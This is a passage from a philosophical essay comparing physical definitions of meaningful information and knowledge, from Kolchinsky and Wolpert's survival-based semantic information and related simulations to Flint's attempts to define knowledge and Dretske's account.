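Since the energy a bit requires doesn't depend on its content, Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare this cost with the benefit to the system. To create a correlation of I bits takes at least I × kT ln 2 of work, under the same physics as Landauer's principle. The system could instead have used that work to reduce its own entropy by I bits. The benefit-to-cost ratio, which they call the thermodynamic multiplier, is therefore

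κ = ΔV / I(X₀;Y₀)

For the food-seeker, κ is 22.1/2.32, or about 9.5. An agent with only the 1.37 bits it needs would get the same benefit at a lower minimum cost, so its κ would be about 16. Useless information lowers κ because it adds to the cost but not to the benefit.

In realistic cases, information can save a system far more energy than the minimum needed to acquire it. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules of free energy is in one of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. Finding out which place takes 1 bit, which requires at least kT ln 2 of energy to acquire. Without this bit, the system goes to the wrong place half the time and so loses half a million joules on average. At 300 kelvin, that loss is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ times the minimum energy needed to acquire the bit.

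Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't claim that any system uses only the minimum energy. A real measurement may need much more, and the environment may supply some of it. They suggest that for a cell, one could instead count the molecules of ATP, its chemical fuel, that it uses for sensing. Their calculation also ignores any energy from the interaction between the system and its environment, which they acknowledge may not always be justified.

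### Information acquired along the way

The birds and the food-seeker have their information from the start, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert call it *stored* semantic information. A bacterium that follows a trail of sugar starts with little information and keeps acquiring more. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert define *observed* semantic information with a different measure of correlation, transfer entropy.

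Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy because mutual information has no direction and can't separate an exchange of information from a shared history. Two clocks that somebody set to the same time have a great deal of mutual information, although neither affects the other. Transfer entropy measures how much the present state of one thing helps to predict the *next* state of another, beyond what the other's own present state already reveals:

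T(Y→X) = H(X_{t+1}|X_t) − H(X_{t+1}|X_t, Y_t) = I(X_{t+1}; Y_t | X_t)

The transfer entropy between the clocks is zero, since each clock's next reading follows from its own last one. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) points out that transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information, not an entropy, despite its name.

Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two places contains food, then looks and remembers. The mutual information between the agent and its environment is zero at the start, so the agent has no stored semantic information. During the first step, 1 bit of transfer entropy passes from the environment to the agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble this bit by changing how the agent responds to its environment, but not how the environment responds to the agent. The agent still forms a belief about where the food is, but it is right only half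 the time. The bit was meaningful if scrambling it makes the agent less likely to survive.

The other definitions stay the same, except that transfer entropy, summed over all the steps until τ, replaces mutual information. The content now belongs to a change in the system. If the system goes from x_t to x_{t+1}, the content is the probability of each state of the environment given that change, under the optimal intervention.

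Kolchinsky and Wolpert define observation as the acquisition of information that a system uses to maintain itself. Two objects that touch may become correlated, but by this definition neither has observed the other unless the correlation helps it maintain itself. Information that passes from a system to its environment can also help the system survive. For example, if we treat a diabetic as the system, an artificial pancreas is part of the environment, and it measures the person's blood sugar and supplies insulin.

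But transfer entropy may not always measure a flow. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that it attributes some influences to one source when they can't be located in any single source. Suppose somebody tosses a coin and toggles a lamp whenever the coin lands heads. If the lamp was equally likely to be on or off, we can't learn anything about the coin from the lamp's new state alone, or about the new state from the coin alone. Yet the transfer entropy from coin to lamp is a full bit, because the coin determines the new state once we know the old one. This seems a limited problem for the theory of meaning, since the final test is how scrambling affects survival. But it is a reason not to assume that every observed bit travelled from the environment into the system.

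### Who chooses the system

All these quantities depend on where we draw the line between system and environment, which timescale we choose, and which starting probabilities we assume. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest any timescale from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years. The scientist also chooses the viability function, although Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid theories in which an outsider assigns a goal to the system. They reply that a viability function, unlike most goals, makes sense for any physical system, and that almost any other goal requires the system to keep existing.

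Kolchinsky and Wolpert also propose making the choices less arbitrary by looking for the divisions, timescales and starting probabilities that give the largest amount or value of semantic information. For example, the starting probabilities with the greatest value describe the conditions in which the system benefits most from being informed. Such a search might find agents automatically, because they suggest that a physical system is an agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. They think a high level of it is necessary for life, but perhaps not sufficient.

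### What has changed since Dretske

Semantic information exists only for a system whose viability depends on it, whereas syntactic information, like the information Dretske described, exists whether or not anybody can use it. A monkey's call may carry the same 0.27 bits about eagles to an elephant as to another monkey, but eagles don't attack elephants, so those bits have no value for the elephant. Dretske also made information relative, but only to what the receiver already knew.

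Defining meaningful information relative to a system also makes it asymmetric, unlike mutual information. The mutual information between a bacterium and the water around it is the same in both directions. But scrambling the correlation between them affects the bacterium's survival, and we would not normally expect it to affect the water's.

Dretske held that a signal either carries the information that an eagle is near or does not. In the newer theory, the amount, value and efficiency of information are all matters of degree and can vary independently. For example, a single bit may be worth half a million joules while a thousand others are worth nothing.

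The theory also doesn't require certainty. If alarm calls affect whether a monkey survives, a call produces a state in the monkey whose content is a 0.67 probability that there is an eagle, even when the call is a false alarm. The theory can therefore explain why unreliable signals matter to animals, which Dretske's definition could not. But it gives up the guarantee of truth that allowed him to define knowledge as belief caused by information.

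## The survival definition in models and hard cases

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's food-seeker lives in a row of five locations, so one can list all its states and every way of scrambling its information. Nobody can do this for most systems, so physicists have since simplified the definition to apply it to larger models.

### How far a forager can miss

In *Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) simulated a forager that moves across a large square at constant speed, burning fuel. Food appears at random places and later decays. When the forager senses food, which it can do from up to 4 units away, it turns towards the food and eats it once within 1 unit. The forager dies when its fuel runs out, and its viability is its expected lifetime.

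The researchers scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor, which made it head off at a random angle from the direction of the food. If the largest possible error on either side is a fraction η of a half-turn, each detection transfers about log₂(1/η) bits from the environment to the forager. A sensor that may point in any direction transfers 0 bits, and one that is never off by more than 90° transfers 1 bit. The simulation ran 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

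Moderate noise made almost no difference to how long the foragers lived. Beyond a certain level, lifetimes fell steeply. The reason is geometrical. A forager that starts *R* units from its food and heads off at an angle θ passes within *R* sin θ of it, so it still eats as long as that distance is no more than its reach, *r*. The critical noise level is therefore

η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

With a reach of 1 and a range of 4, the forager can be off by up to 14.5°, which corresponds to about 3.6 bits per detection. Sowinski and colleagues call this the semantic threshold. Each extra bit adds most to the forager's lifetime near the threshold and very little far above it. The threshold doesn't depend on the forager's speed or how fast it burns fuel. It also stayed the same when the simulated foragers searched in other ways, such as wandering at random until they sensed food.

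A forager with a useless sensor doesn't die at once, because it bumps into some food by chance. By the researchers' formula, at the main simulation's speed, a blind forager that starts with half a tank lives on average 0.83 times as long as a full tank would last, compared with 0.5 times if it found no food.

The plateau isn't perfectly flat, though. A forager that is slightly off course travels a little further to each meal, and at the threshold this can shorten its life by up to about 4%, by the same researchers' estimate. That matters because Kolchinsky and Wolpert count information as meaningless only if scrambling it leaves viability *unchanged*. A perfect sensor transfers infinitely many bits, since it takes infinite precision to specify a direction exactly. If we ignore losses of 4%, the forager needs 3.6 of those bits. If we don't, it needs all of them. So the amount of semantic information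 depends on how small a loss we are willing to overlook, and the definition doesn't set that tolerance. (Kolchinsky and Wolpert themselves rounded viability to five decimal places in their simulations, to avoid results that depended on numerical errors.)

### Daisies and oscillators

Daisyworld is an imaginary planet that Andrew Watson and James Lovelock used in 1983 to illustrate how life could keep a planet habitable. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet, while white daisies reflect it and cool the planet. As the planet's star grows brighter, white daisies replace black ones, and the temperature stays close to what daisies need.

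In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) made the star flicker at random. They treated the two daisy populations as the system, and the star's brightness and the planet's temperature as its environment. Viability was the share of the habitable area that daisies covered. In the simulations, planets with more mutual information between daisies and environment had higher viability. Viability rose sharply at about 2.5 bits and again at about 3.5 bits, though these figures depend on how finely one divides the data. The researchers suggest that a biosphere may need more information to establish itself than to keep going.

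This result is much weaker than the one about the forager, because Sowinski and colleagues didn't scramble anything. Trying every intervention would have taken too much computation, so they don't claim to have found a strict semantic threshold. The lack of information could easily be a result of death rather than its cause. If the daisies have all died, they cover 0% of the planet whatever the star does, and something that never varies has no mutual information with anything.

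*Information-theoretic description of a feedback-control Kuramoto model* (Sowinski, Frank and Ghoshal, 2024) applied the theory to a network of oscillators that influence one another's rhythms. According to Bartlett and colleagues, semantic thresholds appeared there too and depended on which oscillators were connected to which.

### What a cue is worth to a population

Biologists have a related measure, the fitness value of information, which is based on how fast a population grows. It goes back to John Kelly, who in 1956 worked out how much a gambler can gain from a tip.

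An invented plant lives for one year and has two types of seed. In a wet year, each wet-type seed leaves four offspring and each dry-type seed leaves none. In a dry year, the reverse happens. Wet and dry years are equally likely. A population with only one type would die out in the first unfavourable year, so the best policy without any information is to produce equal numbers of each. The population then doubles every year.

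Now suppose a cue, such as the temperature in autumn, predicts the next year's weather. If the cue is always right, all the seeds can be of the correct type, and the population quadruples. One bit of information has added one doubling a year. If the cue is right 90% of the time, the best policy is to make 90% of the seeds match it, and the long-run growth rate is

log₂ 4 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 1.53 doublings a year

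The gain is 0.53 doublings, and the mutual information between cue and weather is 0.53 bits.

No cue can raise the growth rate by more than its mutual information, because a population without the cue can hedge by dividing into groups that each behave as if they had received a different cue. With two equally likely cues, half the population does the right thing, so it falls behind a fully informed population by at most a factor of two a year. The gain can also be smaller than the mutual information. If seeds of the wrong type left two offspring instead of none, an even mixture would triple every year, and a perfect cue would add only 0.42 doublings a year.

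This limit seems to conflict with Kolchinsky and Wolpert's claim that a single bit can bring an arbitrarily large benefit, but their example is a system that can visit only one of two places, so it can't hedge by sending half of itself to each.

Bartlett and colleagues regard the fitness value of information as a special kind of semantic information. But reversing what the cue indicates would not change the limit on this value, just as it would not change the mutual information. A population that took the 90% cue to mean the opposite of what it indicates would roughly halve every year, although the cue would still carry 0.53 bits.

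### An experiment with molecules

Piñero, Sowinski and colleagues (2025), in *Information bounds production in replicator systems*, derived a similar limit for molecules that copy themselves. The molecules are in a tank, with raw material flowing in and the mixture flowing out. Different conditions favour different types of molecule, and the quantity of interest is productivity, the average rate at which copies leave the tank. If the starting mixture is correlated with the coming conditions, the best achievable productivity rises by

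Ω × I(R;Y)

where R is the type that will win, Y is whatever the starting mixture depends on, and Ω converts information into output. Ω is larger when the flow is fast and the winning molecules copy themselves slowly, because slow molecules take longer to recover from a bad start.

They propose testing this with two light-sensitive molecules that the chemist Sijbren Otto and collaborators had already made. The six-unit ring outcompetes the three-unit ring in weak light, and the reverse happens in strong light. The experiment would alternate between two phases.

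1. In the active phase, the tank is open and the light is either weak or strong. The favoured type takes over.
2. In the inactive phase, the tank is closed and dark, and the two types slowly convert into each other.

If the dark phase isn't too long, the mixture at the end still reflects the previous light, so the tank has a memory even though it has no sensor. In simulations where each kind of light tended to repeat, this memory raised productivity, but only by a few per cent. The most productive tank retained only part of the effect of past light. Where weak and strong light tended to alternate, the past was also informative, but the memory lowered productivity because the tank always started with too much of the type that had just outcompeted the other. Using the information would have required a reaction that reversed the proportions, which this system lacks.

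The best mixture doesn't match the odds of weak and strong light, either. In the simulations, the light was weak 65% of the time, but the best starting mixture without memory was 88% six-unit rings. They need this larger starting share because they grow only about a quarter as fast in weak light as their competitors do in strong light.

All the results so far come from mathematics and simulations. Laboratory experiments have shown only that Otto's molecules copy themselves and how fast they do so in different light. Piñero and colleagues used those growth rates in their model, but they assumed that the two types convert into each other at least 50 times more slowly than existing measurements suggest. Chemists would have to slow this reaction down before the experiment could work as planned. Bartlett and colleagues suggest synthetic cells and self-propelled particles as other ways to test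 the theory in a laboratory.

### Who decides what counts as surviving

Each of these studies measured success differently.

| Model | Measure of success | Did the researchers vary the information? |
|---|---|---|
| Food-seeker | Low entropy | Yes, by scrambling what it knows at the start |
| Forager | Expected lifetime | Yes, by adding noise to its sensor |
| Daisyworld | Share of habitable area covered | No |
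| Self-copying molecules | Rate at which copies leave the tank | Yes, by changing how much memory remains |

Kolchinsky and Wolpert wrote in 2018 that the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analysing the system". Bartlett and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, wrote in 2025 that it is "not an externally imposed utility function" but emerges from the dynamics of the system and its environment. The study of the forager likewise calls viability endogenous.

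The two statements are compatible if they concern different things. Once we choose to measure expected lifetime and define death, the forager's dynamics determine how long it lives, but they don't determine whether we should measure lifetime. Bartlett and colleagues say that viability *may* be defined as resisting equilibrium or as avoiding a death-like state, which leaves a choice. The 2018 statement therefore seems more accurate.

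The same information can have positive or negative value depending on how viability is measured. Suppose a sign of drought makes the daisies die back to a few hardy plants, which survive until the rain returns. The information has negative value if viability is the area the daisies cover, but positive value if it is their expected lifetime.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's defence, that a viability function makes sense for any physical system, works when viability is measured by entropy. It fails when viability is measured by the habitable area covered, because a rock has no such area. They also hoped that viability could perhaps be derived objectively, for example from the states towards which a system and its environment tend to settle. This would help if one of those states were obviously death, but a system may settle into several states, and physics gives no basis for choosing which one to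 avoid.

Entropy also has problems as a measure of viability. By that measure, a human who turned into a rhinoceros could be as viable as before. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that whether this is a drawback depends on what we mean by self-maintenance. The reply is reasonable, since a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly hasn't died, but it means we have to decide what the system is before we can say whether it has survived. Low entropy doesn't guarantee survival either. The food-seeker's information was valuable only because, in the model, death had more entropy than life.

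Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, extends the definition to intelligence. A system's useful structure is the information it holds about whatever matters for its viability or its goals. Djordjevic accepts that this criterion comes from outside, as a parameter of the framework that physics alone does not supply, and allows an artificial system's goals to come from its designers. In a toy example, one learner stores the single bit that tells it how to stay viable, a second stores that bit and an irrelevant one, and a third stores only the irrelevant one. The first two have 1 bit of useful structure and the third has none. If the criterion changed so that only the other bit mattered, the third learner would have 1 bit and the first would have none, though nothing inside either had changed. Djordjevic is more candid about the source of the standard than Kolchinsky and Wolpert,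 but gives up their aim of defining meaning without assigning a goal to the system.

### Whose survival, and in which world

A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. If we treat the bee as the system, its information about the intruder has a negative value, because without it the bee would have stayed in the hive. The same information probably has a positive value for the colony. Getting a different answer for each system isn't a flaw in itself, but it means we have to specify the system when we ask what the intruder's smell means.

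Reproduction raises a similar difficulty within a single animal. A male *Photinus* firefly that flies towards a female's flash gains nothing for his own survival and risks meeting a predator that imitates the flash. If only his survival counts, he would do better to ignore it. Yet everyone in the debate about fireflies takes the flash to mean that a mate is available. We can get this result by measuring growth in numbers instead of survival, as the fitness value of information does, but that changes the standard again.

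Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the boundary, timescale and starting probabilities that maximise the amount or value of semantic information. This makes the choices less arbitrary, but it may select conditions the system doesn't live in. If the food-seeker's target is always correct at the start, its information is most valuable when food appears only at the two ends of the row, because scrambling then makes it miss the food half the time instead of 24% of the time. In that world it has 1 bit of semantic information instead of 1.37. Maximising finds the conditions in which knowledge is most useful to the food-seeker, but we wanted to know what its state means in the conditions it faces.

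### Beliefs about distant galaxies

An astronomer may believe that a certain galaxy is 50 million light years away. Scrambling the correlation between her belief and the galaxy would not normally shorten her life, so by the survival definition the belief has no semantic content about the galaxy. But the belief clearly does have content about the galaxy, namely that it is 50 million light years away.

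The astronomer lives on her salary, which depends on what her colleagues accept. A wrong belief about the galaxy might lose her the job, but she would keep it if they all made the same mistake, and she might lose it if she alone were right. The information relevant to her survival would therefore be about her colleagues' opinions, and about the galaxy only to the extent that those opinions correlate with the facts about it.

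Rovelli would call the belief indirectly meaningful, since it might one day help somebody learn something useful. That may give it some meaning, but the usefulness of a later discovery doesn't explain why the present belief represents a distance of 50 million light years rather than 60 million. Kolchinsky and Wolpert can answer more simply, because they say their framework sidesteps the question of what internal models or representations a system uses. If so, it isn't a theory of what beliefs are about, and the galaxy example doesn't refute it. The example does, however, limit how much of the ordinary notion of meaning their definition can replace.

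Roman Krzanowski, in *Does purely physical information have meaning?*, objects to Rovelli more generally. He argues that if a bacterium that avoids poison has found meaning in its surroundings, so have plants and single cells everywhere, and the word "meaning" no longer denotes what it was supposed to. He thinks this trivialises meaning and comes close to panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. He also objects that Rovelli's measure of information brings in Shannon's picture of agents exchanging messages.

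Neither of these last two charges seems fair. The survival definition assigns almost no valuable information to rocks and hurricanes, so it doesn't imply that meaning is everywhere, and Rovelli's measure only counts which combinations of states are possible, which requires no sender. Krzanowski holds that physical information is meaningless until a cognitive agent gives it a meaning, but he grants that nobody knows precisely how agents do this, so his view leaves unexplained what Rovelli was trying to explain. The complaint about the word does have some merit. Piñero and colleagues, again including Kolchinsky, call such information "functional", which seems a better name for correlations that are useful to a bacterium or a tank of molecules.

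### Harm and error

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's version of misrepresentation is a negative value of information, but their own simulation shows that information can be harmful without any error. The agent that moves away from its target responds badly, although it isn't mistaken about where the food is.

By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition of content, a target at location 1 means that the food is certainly there, which is true. A different reading, close to the one Millikan would give, is that an agent that avoids a place treats it as having no food, so its state means that there is no food there, which is false.

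Errors can also occur without causing harm on average. Alarm calls benefit the monkeys overall, although a third are false alarms. But a false alarm doesn't make the content of the listener's state false, because that content is only a 0.67 probability of an eagle. Similarly, a dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 67% chance of rain.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define a measure for single occasions, the pointwise mutual information that remains under the optimal intervention. If only the presence of an eagle matters to the monkey's survival, this is still 2.74 bits for a correct call and −1.43 bits for a false alarm. A particular call can therefore be classed as *misleading*. But a forecast can mislead us without being false, and we would still have to explain why the call means that an eagle is near and not merely that one is fairly likely.

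The most promising remedy is to define the call's content as the condition the response needs in order to help. Looking up improves a monkey's chances only if there is an eagle, so the call would mean that an eagle is present, and it would be false when there was none. Viability would measure whether looking up had helped. This would combine the survival definition with Millikan's theory, or with the functional content of Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, but it would also share their difficulties. For example, looking up also helps only if the monkey has somewhere to hide, and few people would say that the call means there is a bush nearby.

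## Whether knowledge can be defined in physical terms

Dretske defined knowledge in terms of information and belief, and belief turned out to be the hardest part of his theory to explain. A physical definition of knowledge without reference to belief would be simpler, if it is possible. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Flint (2021) asked what it would mean, in physical terms, for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed system.

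Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, wanted a definition of knowledge that did not take agents or computers for granted and that attributed knowledge to anything that steers the future towards a goal. His example is a shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. If somebody claims that knowledge is building up in one corner, the definition should settle whether the claim is true. Flint tried four definitions and rejected them all.

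### Resemblance

Flint's first candidate definition is that knowledge accumulates in a region as the region increasingly resembles the whole system. This fits a sailor drawing a chart, since the lines on the paper gradually take the shape of the coast. But a computer can store the same chart as zeros and ones. The electric charges in its memory look nothing like a coast, and nobody could recognise the chart from a snapshot of them.

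We could allow a decoder that turns the file back into a picture. But if any decoder is allowed, every file resembles every coast, because the decoder could contain the picture itself. A commenter, Chris Leong, argued that particles represent something only within an interpretative frame, and suggested looking for the simplest frame that works. That would penalise decoders that contain the picture, but it would not exclude accidental resemblances. A cloud that briefly drifts into the shape of a coast needs no decoder, yet its shape does not depend on the coast.

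### Why mutual information is too cheap

Mutual information does measure dependence, and it stays the same however a computer stores the chart. Flint's next candidate definition is therefore that knowledge accumulates in a region when its mutual information with the rest of the system increases.

His counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light reflected from the Earth strikes the rock, and each photon may slightly alter its surface. The rock thus acquires an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs, but it doesn't know anything about them. Even if each mark carried only a millionth of a bit, a billion marks would carry 1,000 bits, provided they were independent clues to different things. The monkeys' alarm calls carry 0.27 bits. Heat would disturb many of the marks, but it would have to destroy nearly all of them to reduce the rock's total to that amount.

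One commenter, duck_master, accepted the conclusion, arguing that the rock, considered down to its smallest particles, does know about human affairs because somebody who examined it for long enough could find out about them. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent in that case. duck_master answered that an object can lack knowledge of a *particular* fact if nothing connects the object with that fact. This is consistent, but it makes ignorance very rare. For example, a person in a lit room would know the position of everything that had reflected light onto their skin.

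Mutual information also depends on more than the state of the container. It requires a probability for each combination of states, and a single container is in only one state at a time. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, holds that such probabilities reflect the uncertainty of a particular agent, such as a scientist making a prediction. We could instead imagine many containers and count how often each combination occurs, but then we would have to decide what varies from one container to the next.

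### Recorders and models

The rock's traces are hard to read, whereas a computer stores its data in a form it can use. *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, the post on Flint's third candidate, tries to define this difference. A digital abstraction layer is a way of sorting a system's detailed physical states into groups so that the current group is enough to predict the next. In a memory cell, for example, many arrangements of electrons count as "high" and the rest as "low", and we can predict what a program will do next without knowing where any electron is. The four bases of DNA, which store 2 bits each, are another example. Knowledge would then be the mutual information between the groups in such a layer and the detailed state of the whole system. The photon marks on a rock don't count as knowledge under this definition because they form no such layer.

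A commenter found a flaw in the mathematics. The detailed state of the whole system includes the detailed state of the memory, which determines the group the memory is in. If G is the group and D the detailed state, then

I(G;D) = H(G) − H(G|D) = H(G)

Because the definition measures the memory's mutual information with a system that includes the memory itself, the supposed knowledge is just the memory's entropy. A memory filled with the results of coin tosses would score as high as any other of its size. Flint conceded this. We can repair the definition by measuring mutual information only with the memory's surroundings, but it would then exclude a computer that studies its own circuits, which Flint had hoped to include.

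The requirement of prediction also has to allow for inputs, so that the current group and the input together determine the next group. If the current group alone always determined the next one, nothing from outside could affect the memory, and a computer could never learn anything from its camera.

Flint's own counterexample would survive both repairs. Compare a computer that stores every image from its camera with one that uses the images to build a model of its surroundings and then deletes them. If M is a model computed from the images R, and W is the world outside, then

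I(M;W) ≤ I(R;W)

No calculation can add information about the world that the images lacked. By this definition, replacing recordings with a good theory can never increase knowledge and usually reduces it.

Dretske, by contrast, thought that recognising anything requires this kind of loss. *Sensation and Perception* (Dretske, 1981), an excerpt from his book, describes a device that tells learner drivers when to change gear. A speedometer registers any of 100 equally likely speeds, which is 6.64 bits of information. A converter then sounds one of four tones, for speeds of 0–14, 15–24, 25–49 and 50–99 miles an hour. The tones carry only 1.74 bits on average, but the converter classifies 32 and 43 miles an hour together, as speeds that call for the same gear.

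Dretske's point explains why the recorder's larger store of information doesn't amount to more knowledge. It doesn't give us a way to measure knowledge, because a recorder that kept only every fiftieth image would also discard information without recognising anything. The tones are useful because they keep the information a driver needs, which depends on what drivers do.

### Knowledge as commitment

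Flint's last candidate definition is that knowledge accumulates when an entity's actions become more finely tuned to one particular state of its surroundings. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, gives the example of a computer that must send a message to a satellite and has enough power to transmit only once. At first the computer could succeed with the satellite almost anywhere, because it still has time to search. As it learns, it can cope with fewer possible positions, and just before it transmits, it will succeed only if the satellite is where it has calculated.

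This suggests a test. Let an entity spend some time in one environment, then suddenly move it to another, and compare its performance there with how it would have done had it been there from the start. If V measures performance, the entity's knowledge of the first environment is the average, over many similar environments e′, of

V(in e′ from the start) − V(moved to e′ partway through)

Flint applies the test to three go-karts that are about to turn right.

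1. One uses a camera to work out the shape of the bend and plans its steering. If we swapped the bend for a left-hand one at the last moment, it would steer badly, so it knew something about the bend.
2. Another drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects itself and carries on. The swap makes no difference to it, so it knew nothing.
3. The last drives like the second but records everything its sensors detect. The swap makes no difference to it either, although it has more mutual information with the track than the planner does.

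The test classifies the recorder correctly, unlike the definitions based on mutual information. But it seems to measure commitment and slowness to revise as much as knowledge. A go-kart that could work out a new bend in a thousandth of a second would lose almost nothing in the swap, though it would know the track at least as well as a slower one. An empty bobsleigh knows nothing about the bend, but once the ice has swung it to the right, it is committed and would do very badly if the track suddenly curved left.

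### The map that sank

Flint rejected the definition for a different reason. In Flint's counterexample, a ship's crew draw an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anybody uses the map. Nobody's actions ever depended on it, so by this definition no knowledge accumulated on board. Yet a visitor could have watched the crew draw the map.

A commenter called Pattern saw no big problem, since knowledge is often lost when somebody dies. Flint answered that the crew can lose knowledge only if they had it first, and by this definition they never did. He added that it shouldn't matter whether the ship was sailing towards a storm certain to destroy it.

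We might appeal instead to what the crew *could* have done. The commenter johnswentworth described a way to make this precise, which he had found useful for studying knowledge in economics. An agent chooses an action for every possible state of the world, and ignorance constrains these choices, because an agent who can't distinguish two states must act the same way in both. His example is a medieval smith whose iron may have either of two compositions. If there are two ways of treating iron, a smith who can't tell the compositions apart has two possible policies, always using one treatment or always using the other. If somebody hands him a paper whose symbols depend on the composition, he has four policies, including the one that treats each kind of iron correctly.

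This is the best reply to the example of the ship. The map gave the crew more policies to choose from, such as steering east of a reef if the reef was to the west and west of it otherwise, whether or not they lived to choose one. But the reply relies on agents with options, which Flint wanted to define rather than assume. It also needs a limit on what counts as an option, because with a good enough laboratory the crew could perhaps have read the position of the reef from marks on a rock.

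In a comment, Charlie Steiner thought that we call the map knowledge because we expect people who can read maps to be around. If so, we can't tell whether an object contains knowledge by examining its atoms alone, because we also need to know who might read it.

### Dretske and the survival definition on the same cases

Dretske's analysis and the survival definition give different verdicts on Flint's examples.

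| Case | Flint's test of moving the entity | Dretske | Survival definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock orbiting the Earth | No knowledge | At most information, since a rock has no beliefs | Almost nothing meaningful |
| A go-kart that records everything and uses none of it | No knowledge | At most information | Nothing meaningful |
| A go-kart that plans its turns | Knowledge of the bend | Knowledge only if its model of the bend is a belief | Meaningful, if a crash would destroy it |
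| A doomed ship with an unused map | No knowledge | The mapmaker knows the coast | Nothing meaningful by the time the ship sinks |

Dretske's answer about the ship seems the most natural. Seeing the coast caused the mapmaker's beliefs about it, so the mapmaker had knowledge, whatever happened afterwards. The map had no knowledge, but a reader could have gained knowledge from the information it carried. Flint may have made his search harder than necessary by wanting a single definition to cover both what a knower has and what a document holds.

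Dretske can give this answer only because he starts with a believer. To apply his analysis to the shipping container, we would first have to find the beliefs in it. On his account, these are internal states that acquired, through learning, the role of carrying a certain kind of information. Learning consists of physical events, so the definition is still physical. But as with Swampman, two containers in exactly the same state could then differ in what their contents know if they had different histories.

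The survival definition does not require believers, and it can be applied to a container once we choose a system, a timescale and a measure of viability. It fails to count the ship's map as knowledge for the same reason that it fails to count an astronomer's idle belief about a distant galaxy. If the storm will sink the ship anyway, scrambling the map does not change whether the ship is afloat afterwards. Over a few hours the map might matter, because it could keep the ship off the rocks until the storm arrived. But it would be strange if the crew's knowledge of the coast depended on how far ahead we looked.

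### Present and accessible information

Dretske held that information exists whether or not anybody knows how to extract it, but knowledge requires more. A child looking at daffodils may have better eyesight than her teacher, and so receive more information from the flowers, but only the teacher knows what they are. A system can therefore learn something from a correlation only if the correlation is accessible to it.

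Mutual information doesn't measure whether someone can work out what their information implies. If somebody multiplies two huge prime numbers and tells you the product, you have all the information about which primes they were, since no other pair of primes gives that product. Finding them may still take more calculation than you could ever do. Wolpert uses this case against the standard logic of knowledge, in which anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it.

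The commenter Chloe Thompson proposed measuring knowledge by the length of computer programs. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces a description x, and K(x|r) the length of the shortest program that produces x when it can consult an object r. The knowledge of x in r would be

K(x) − K(x|r)

But a very short program can find the two primes from their product by trying one number after another. The product therefore scores highly, even if the program would run for billions of years. Thompson soon realized that the proposal measures the length of a program, not its running time, and that on average it comes close to Shannon's mutual information anyway.

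For duck_master, an object contains *actionable* knowledge of a fact if it represents the fact so simply that somebody could easily act on it. A computer that stored only a scrambled code for each observation would fail this test if nobody could feasibly reverse the code. Flint doubted that simplicity was enough. Notches in a piece of wood could record the moon's path over many nights very simply, but a textbook of Newtonian mechanics is far more useful, even in a complicated file format, seemingly because it helps answer many more questions.

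Wolpert makes answering questions central to knowledge. He objects that the standard logic would allow us to say that a rock on the moon knows whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on that, although no rock can answer a question about it. His alternative begins with what he calls an inference device. Let u be a complete history of the universe. The device consists of two functions, X(u), the question it considers, and Y(u), its answer, which is yes or no. It infers a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a question x such that

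whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) is "yes" if and only if Γ(u) = γ

Observing, predicting, remembering and controlling something all have this structure. Wolpert treats the definition as minimal and adds further structure to define knowledge, which is necessary because X and Y can be any functions of the history. For example, suppose a coin lies beside the rock on the moon. Heads stands for the question "Is it sunny?" and tails for "Is it dark?", and the answer is "yes" when the rock is warm and the coin shows heads, or when the rock is cold and the coin shows tails. All the answers are correct, so the rock and the coin together form an inference device. But we don't believe that they know anything, because nothing in the rock responds to the coin and the "answer" exists only in our description.

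We can measure access physically by fixing a reader, a set of questions and a time limit, then counting how many more questions the reader answers correctly with the object than without it. Flint asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artefact whose inscriptions explain the structure of the universe to any intelligent species that finds it. By this measure the difference is large, because a great many readers could learn from the artefact quickly and hardly any could learn as much from the rock. A region would *have* knowledge, rather than merely store it, only if it also contained the reader.

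This measure is relative to a reader and a set of questions, but that doesn't make it subjective. It is harder to say in physical terms what an answer is. Scrambling the correlation between a system and its surroundings to see what changes, as in the survival definition, isn't enough, because scrambling the photon marks on a rock also changes the rock's later states, down to the motion of its electrons. Dretske counts only effects on belief, the survival definition only effects on survival, and Flint's last candidate only effects on how well an entity performs. We can use physics to trace the light from a coast to a sailor's shout of "Land!" and to the slight warming of a rock, but its equations don't distinguish the shout, which is an answer, from the warming, which is only an effect.
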